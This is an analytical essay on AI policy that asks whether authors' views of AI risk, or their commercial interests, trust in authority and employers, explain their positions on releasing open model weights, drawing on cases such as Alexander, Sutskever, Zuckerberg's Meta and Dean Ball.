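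Alexander and Zvi agree on most of the facts. Both put the lag at roughly six months, expect open weights to become unsustainable at some level of ability, and doubt that governments will act before something goes wrong. Neither wants a ban now. They differ mainly on tactics. Zvi thinks people must keep hearing that open frontier models are unsafe. Alexander would state his prediction honestly and then drop the subject, because he expects supporters of open weights to win any fight over preventive rules and wants to save his influence for the danger of superintelligence. If Alexander came to think his side could win such a fight without losing much influence, he could decide to campaign without changing any of his probabilities.

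Bourgon and Dickson disagree about what governments can do. Dickson thinks global restrictions on open models may be impossible without a catastrophe, while Bourgon thinks a global agreement is worth pursuing now. But they are considering different measures. A ban on possessing models would require governments to search millions of computers, whereas the halt Bourgon proposes concerns specialised chips and enormous data centres, which are harder to hide. It would limit the creation of more powerful models, both open and closed, but would not recall those already published. Alexander, who supports a pause, gives a 15% chance that talks between the United States and China would produce a good agreement if the Americans decided today to seek one, and a 40% chance that the two countries will reach one before AI becomes unstoppable.

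Ngo thought in 2024 that almost everyone wanted great care with models able to design new weapons of mass destruction, and that the real disagreement was over how many procedural rules to lock in beforehand. He blamed this disagreement on a breakdown of trust between people worried about AI safety and people who want faster progress. Bourgon's readiness to publish every model that doesn't carry such dangers and Zvi's acceptance of a threshold both fit this description. Neither says exactly where the line should be, or who should decide whether a model has crossed it.

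## Do the stated risks explain the positions, or do other things?

An author who fears concentrated power and supports open weights may have reasoned from the fear to the position, or may have liked open weights first and found the reason later. The finished essay would probably look much the same either way. Authors who changed their position are better evidence, because a reader can check what else changed at the time. If an author's division of risk determines their position, that division should have changed too. An author whose fears stayed the same may have revised their estimate of the effect of release, or may have changed position because of money, staff or politics, which are not part of the risk assessment.

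### Alexander's changed picture of AI

Scott Alexander is neutral about open weights today, but he was one of several people who objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open. In a footnote to his August essay in Astral Codex Ten, he explains that the critics of 2016 did not yet know about computing power, training or scaling (improving models by training larger ones on more data). They assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, in which case anybody with an open model could have run their own frontier lab. Alexander finds the present situation less frightening because people can use an open model but can't improve it.

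He therefore attributes his change of view to a new estimate of what release does. He doesn't say that he now fears takeover less, though he gives no figures from 2016 to compare. In the worked example, if the author who fears misalignment thinks release raises misalignment risk by 20%, release adds 3.6 points to that author's total. If the same author comes to think release has no effect on misalignment, it adds only 0.4 points. That revision removes most of the author's reason for opposing release without changing the risk split.

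Alexander's explanation also implies that his position could change back. If AI systems become good at improving open models, as Locus has started to do, owning the weights would again come closer to owning a lab. By his own reasoning, he should then become more worried about release, even if he still fears the same catastrophe most. He doesn't draw that conclusion.

### OpenAI's planned retreat and partial return

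OpenAI began in 2015 as an open organisation, and Elon Musk argued at the time that spreading AI widely was the best defence against its misuse. In a 2016 email reproduced by Willison (2024), Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, explained to colleagues why the openness should not last. He was worried about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes vastly more capable too quickly for anyone to respond. If safe AI is also harder to build than unsafe AI, he argued, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and said the company did not have to share the science.

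Sutskever's argument combines misuse and misalignment, since it involves a reckless developer building a system that nobody can control. He expected the same publication policy to become more dangerous as the science advanced, so his forecast of a change in policy depends on the effect of release, not on any reported change in his fears. But he also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the short and possibly the medium term because it helped with recruitment, a reason unrelated to catastrophe.

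Sutskever and Alexander had a similar worry in 2016, that outsiders would build dangerous AI from what OpenAI published, but they view the need for hardware differently. Alexander is now reassured that downloading a model doesn't turn anyone into a frontier lab. Sutskever already assumed that the dangerous person would have plenty of hardware. Alexander's point is a good reason to worry less about hobbyists, but a much weaker reason to worry less about a rich and careless competitor.

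In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b. The decision fits a concern for safety, because the company first tested a malicious version. It fits commercial interest equally well, because OpenAI kept its strongest models closed. Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that OpenAI offers some open models but concentrates on closed systems, whose sales pay for building AI. A company that published only safe models would mostly publish the same ones as a company that published only models that didn't threaten its sales. They would differ over an older model that had become harmless but still had paying customers, which the first company could publish and the second would hold back.

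Sutskever had also left OpenAI by the time of the 2025 release, so his email is weak evidence of what the company's leaders were thinking then. Boaz Barak, whom Zvi quotes, says there is no "OpenAI consensus" on many of the topics he writes about. The company may therefore not have a single division of AI risk that could explain its policy.

### Meta's changes of course

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for openness in 2024, when Meta was publishing its Llama models. On 30 July 2025, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Fortune (2025) took this to mean that Meta's AI might soon be too powerful to leave open. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence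 Group* (2026) describes as a pivot from its open strategy.

By July 2026 Zuckerberg supported the industry letter against restricting open weights. On 10 August, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he promised to resume releasing "some" open models soon and opposed restricting foreign ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model that runs on a personal computer, that same day and announced that developers would get access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2.

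Zuckerberg's fear of concentrated power seems to have lasted throughout. In the cautious 2025 essay he already criticised people who want to direct superintelligence centrally. He made the same complaint at much greater length in 2026, in an essay that Chan and Ortutay (2026) covered under the headline *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. A constant fear can't explain why his policy went from open to closed and part of the way back. The "novel safety concerns" of 2025 might explain the move towards closure, but he never specified them. Growing concern about safety would also be an odd explanation for the return, because AI was much more capable in August 2026, when he promised new releases.

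Meta's difficulties with its own models fit the dates better. According to VentureBeat, Llama 4 met a mixed reception in 2025, followed by admissions that Meta had gamed benchmarks. That summer, Zuckerberg reorganised the company's AI work under a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and wrote his warning about open source. In 2026, he explained the return to releases by saying that the new division was up and running. A company rebuilding its research might stop publishing models for a year without changing its mind about danger, although both explanations could be true.

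Zuckerberg also writes that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". Anyone who believes this has a commercial reason to keep the best model closed, however much they fear concentration. PPC Land points out that he never mentions advertising in the essay, although it brought Meta $59.36 billion in one quarter and pays for the computing power he describes. That income probably makes it easier for Meta to give models away than for a company that depends on selling access to them. But Meta depended on advertising throughout these years, so advertising doesn't explain the changes either.

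Zuckerberg may also have fitted his account of the risks in the 2026 essay to his conclusion. He treats misuse, government tyranny, competition with China and loss of control over AI all as problems about the balance of power. In one of his examples, a single person with a superintelligent lawyer would win unfairly in court, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. On this view, spreading AI widely helps with every risk, so he doesn't have to weigh one kind of risk against another.

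The lawyer comparison works badly for biology, because giving everyone a superintelligent virologist does not make anybody immune. Zuckerberg seems to see this, since he relies on controlling physical materials and approving new treatments faster to reduce biological risk. He also says he would adjust the strategy if harmful cases began to appear.

Zuckerberg's argument does not imply that Meta should publish its strongest weights. Much of the distribution he describes is free or cheap access to Meta's own services, with an auction to set the price of extra computing power. His "most dangerous scenario" is a lab that trains a powerful model and keeps it for itself, and giving the public access to a closed model would avoid that.

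### How much does commercial interest explain?

People on each side most readily attribute the other's position to commercial interest, but the business model that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI share can't explain why they split over the July 2026 letter. All three depend on selling closed models, yet Google and OpenAI signed. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

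One early attempt to explain the signatures by financial interest failed within days. On 25 July, 吕 (2026) argued in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI and Anthropic had stayed silent while 25 other organisations signed because both were preparing to go public at valuations close to $1 trillion, which rested on closed models and expensive access. OpenAI signed that same weekend, and the text it signed also defends legitimate distillation, as Willison notes.

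Someone who favors the commercial explanation could reply that signing is a small commitment, since it doesn't oblige a company to publish anything, and that it earned OpenAI some goodwill while Anthropic became unpopular. That may be true, but if commercial interest would also have explained a refusal, it does little to explain why OpenAI signed.

The explanation works better for companies that gain directly from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run them, and 吕 reports that it plans to spend $26 billion over five years on developing open-weight models and the businesses around them. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI and also rents computers to people who use open models, so it profits from both. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back start-ups that could never afford to train a large model. These interests are enough to explain why the companies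 and investors signed, though they may also hold a view about AI catastrophe.

In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) finds self-interest on every side, including among academics, whose research depends on open models. Artzi, who teaches at Cornell, admits to sharing that interest and discloses a job at Google DeepMind. Hugging Face has an interest too. After the July attack, according to Artzi, it proposed a settlement in which OpenAI would give $100 million to Hugging Face's platform. Artzi still takes the arguments seriously, writing that open models could reduce concentration of power and protect privacy, and that the security objections to them are "not invalid". So an interested party may still be right, and its interest may mainly affect which of several good arguments it repeats.

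Axios suggests that the labs also differ in style, with Anthropic more willing than OpenAI to be openly confrontational, even when the two are close intellectually and commercially. Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon over military use of Claude and with much of the industry over regulation, and refusing a popular letter fits that pattern. Amodei's ranking of the dangers also gives him reasons to reject parts of the letter, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

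### Ball's case against a world of open models

Dean Ball's position in his July 2026 post about Kimi K3 seems at first to rest on none of the three risks. Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, thought open weights of K3's ability made the world "a bit more dangerous, but not so much more that you'll really notice". His main objections in the post, which Zvi reproduces, are economic and political. He argues that open models discourage investment in better ones. He also thinks a world dominated by open models would probably end in "full AI communism", a "dystopian hellscape" in which the state provides AI as public infrastructure.

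The second objection follows from the first. If anyone can copy a model for free, private investors have little reason to pay for the next one, and developers will turn to the government. Ball says that when he worked in the White House, supporters of faster AI progress were already lobbying him for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models at a subsidy and then give them away.

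In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) replies that a cheap commodity is not communism, since private companies and volunteers supply open-source software even though it is free. Linux copies many functions of Windows, but it became the basis of Android and much of the cloud industry, so the profits moved elsewhere. Stout also sees a contradiction in Ball's case. If customers still pay for the best models, free ones do little harm, and if customers switch, the best models weren't worth the price.

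The comparison with Linux is weak on funding. Artzi points out that open-source software relies on contributed labour, whereas training a model also takes a lot of hardware and energy. Nathan Lambert, the host of Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, was building open models himself at the time, but he doubted that any company would give away something that cost a trillion dollars to make.

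Ball can also avoid the contradiction, because the best model may be valuable only for a short time. In June 2026 he wrote that labs must recover their costs in the few months after a release, before the model falls behind the frontier and competition reduces its profits (quoted in Willison 2026). Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on a model and earns $2 billion a month from it until an open model catches up. The lab makes a profit of $2 billion if the lag is six months, but loses $2 billion if it is four. A shorter lag could therefore discourage investment even if customers value the frontier highly.

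Ball's argument is therefore mostly about the benefit of faster progress, which the sum leaves out. Two people who divide AI risk the same way could still disagree about open weights if only one of them wants the frontier to move quickly.

But fear of concentrated power may explain some of Ball's view. In the Interconnects interview, recorded in early 2026 during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, he said he had taken up AI policy because he expected governments to want control of AI, partly for bad reasons. He called open weights the "insurance policy" and added that foreign governments fear an American president could switch off public services that depend on closed American models. Someone who distrusts the state could consistently want open models as a way out and still fear a world where the state supplies all the AI. This is an inference, because Ball doesn't make the connection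 in the July post.

Ball also treats misuse as a limit on openness. In 2024 he praised openness but wrote that frontier AI might one day be too dangerous to publish. After the K3 post he said that the world was approaching that point for national security reasons but had not reached it. His 2024 caveat makes it easier to believe that growing capability changed his emphasis. His new employer seems a less likely cause. Zvi writes that Ball was making this kind of comment before he joined OpenAI, and in the interview Ball had already called a world of commoditised models "really bleak".

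### Trust in authority and attitudes to technology

Rob Wiblin proposed a different hidden cause in his 2024 interview with Vitalik Buterin for 80,000 Hours. He suggested that distrust of central authority affects which technical arguments people believe. Some people who appear to be arguing about whether rogue AI is a serious technical risk may really be objecting to any plan that gives a central authority more control. Others dislike central control but can accept it for the sake of safety, so they have no trouble admitting that rogue AI is dangerous.

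Wiblin applied the idea to himself. He attributed his tendency to trust governments to growing up in Australia in the 1990s and 2000s, with kind parents, a good school and a government that made mistakes but wasn't malevolent. Buterin replied that he comes from Russia. He also denied that distrust is peculiar to American libertarians. When countries ban American technology, he said, half of the argument is fear of American spying. Some people might accept control of AI by their own government, but few would accept control by a randomly chosen major government.

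It is hard to say whether trust is an alternative explanation to the risk split or a cause of it. If distrust makes an author assign more of the danger to power concentration, trust explains the split, and the split still explains the position. But trust can also affect the position directly. Ryan Greenblatt accepts the deaths he expects from open weights partly because he doubts that governments and companies will handle later risks well. This doubt changes his conclusion without making concentrated power his main fear. Amodei doesn't fit well on a simple scale from trust to distrust, because he fears the Chinese government most and wants the US government to have the power to block releases. Wiblin's idea probably has to specify which authority a person trusts.

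General attitudes to technology explain the positions less well. Ball and David Sacks both want the United States to move fast, but they took opposite sides over K3. Zuckerberg was equally optimistic in his 2025 and 2026 essays, both of which describe how technology freed most people from farming, but Meta's release policy changed.

These other influences may matter most when an author's estimates don't settle the question. Wiblin called his own estimate of around 10% almost the most inconvenient figure possible. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 1,000 can reasonably press ahead, and someone who thinks it is one in two will want a drastic change of course. In between, he found it unclear whether the benefits were worth the risk. Similarly, upbringing, employer and temperament can have more influence when the estimated benefits and harms of releasing a model nearly cancel out, as they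 do for the author in the worked example who fears misalignment.

### What surveys can add

No known survey asks the same people both how they divide AI risk and whether developers should publish weights. The closest studies each cover part of the question.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that AI experts were split in a 2025 YouCongress poll on whether to ban future open-source models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction. Because the question stipulates the danger, the split suggests that experts can agree a model could help people build such weapons and still disagree about banning it. But respondents may have imagined models that would help to very different degrees, and we can't tell from the poll question what else they feared.

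*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a nationally representative 2023 survey of 1,099 people in the United States. It examines whether trust in government and AI companies, trust in the technology, and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI down or banning some advanced kinds. This is close to a test of Wiblin's idea, but the outcomes concern AI in general. A person might want slower development and still prefer open models to closed ones.

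*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the experts least familiar with AI safety are also the least concerned about catastrophe. Many skilled machine-learning researchers knew little about AI safety's central concepts. Familiarity with the field might therefore help explain both how dangerous a person thinks AI is and their view of open weights. But the worry could come first, since worried people have more reason to read about safety.

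A direct survey would have to record each person's total risk estimate, how they divide it among risks, what effects they expect from release, and their position. Preferably, it would also record their employer and trust in government. It would need a fairly large sample. Suppose 70% of people who most fear concentration support release, against 40% of those who most fear misuse. Even if the two groups didn't really differ, a gap of at least 30 points in either direction would appear by chance about a quarter of the time with ten people in each group, but almost never with 100 in each.

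### The limits of individual cases

Perhaps a few dozen authors have positions on record, and they are unusual in caring enough about open weights to write about them. Researchers who have no firm view rarely publish an essay. Several of the authors also respond to one another. Buterin's latest essay is a reply to Scott Alexander, and Zvi built much of a post around Ball's comments. If two authors who have read the same arguments give the same reason, that is less than two independent pieces of evidence.

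Hostility can also keep people from publishing their views. Ball's post on K3 drew so many attacks on his employer and motives that he said the quick public writing he used to do had become effectively impossible. If other lab employees have reached the same conclusion, the available essays underrepresent people who work on closed models and doubt the case for open ones.

Few authors put numbers on the risks, which makes it easy to fit the risks to a position already held. A supporter of release can attribute more of the total risk to concentration of power, assume that defenders gain more than attackers, or count a coup as concentration of power when an opponent would call it misuse. Each choice may be sincere and reasonable, but a reader can't tell from the finished argument whether the author's view of the risks or their position on release came first.

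Ball's 2024 remark and Sutskever's email are stronger evidence than an account written after the change, because a prediction made in advance is harder to explain away. An estimate that weakens its author's own case is also good evidence. Greenblatt published an estimate of 100,000 deaths a year from a policy he thinks is probably beneficial, and someone merely looking for reasons to support open weights would have had little reason to produce it.
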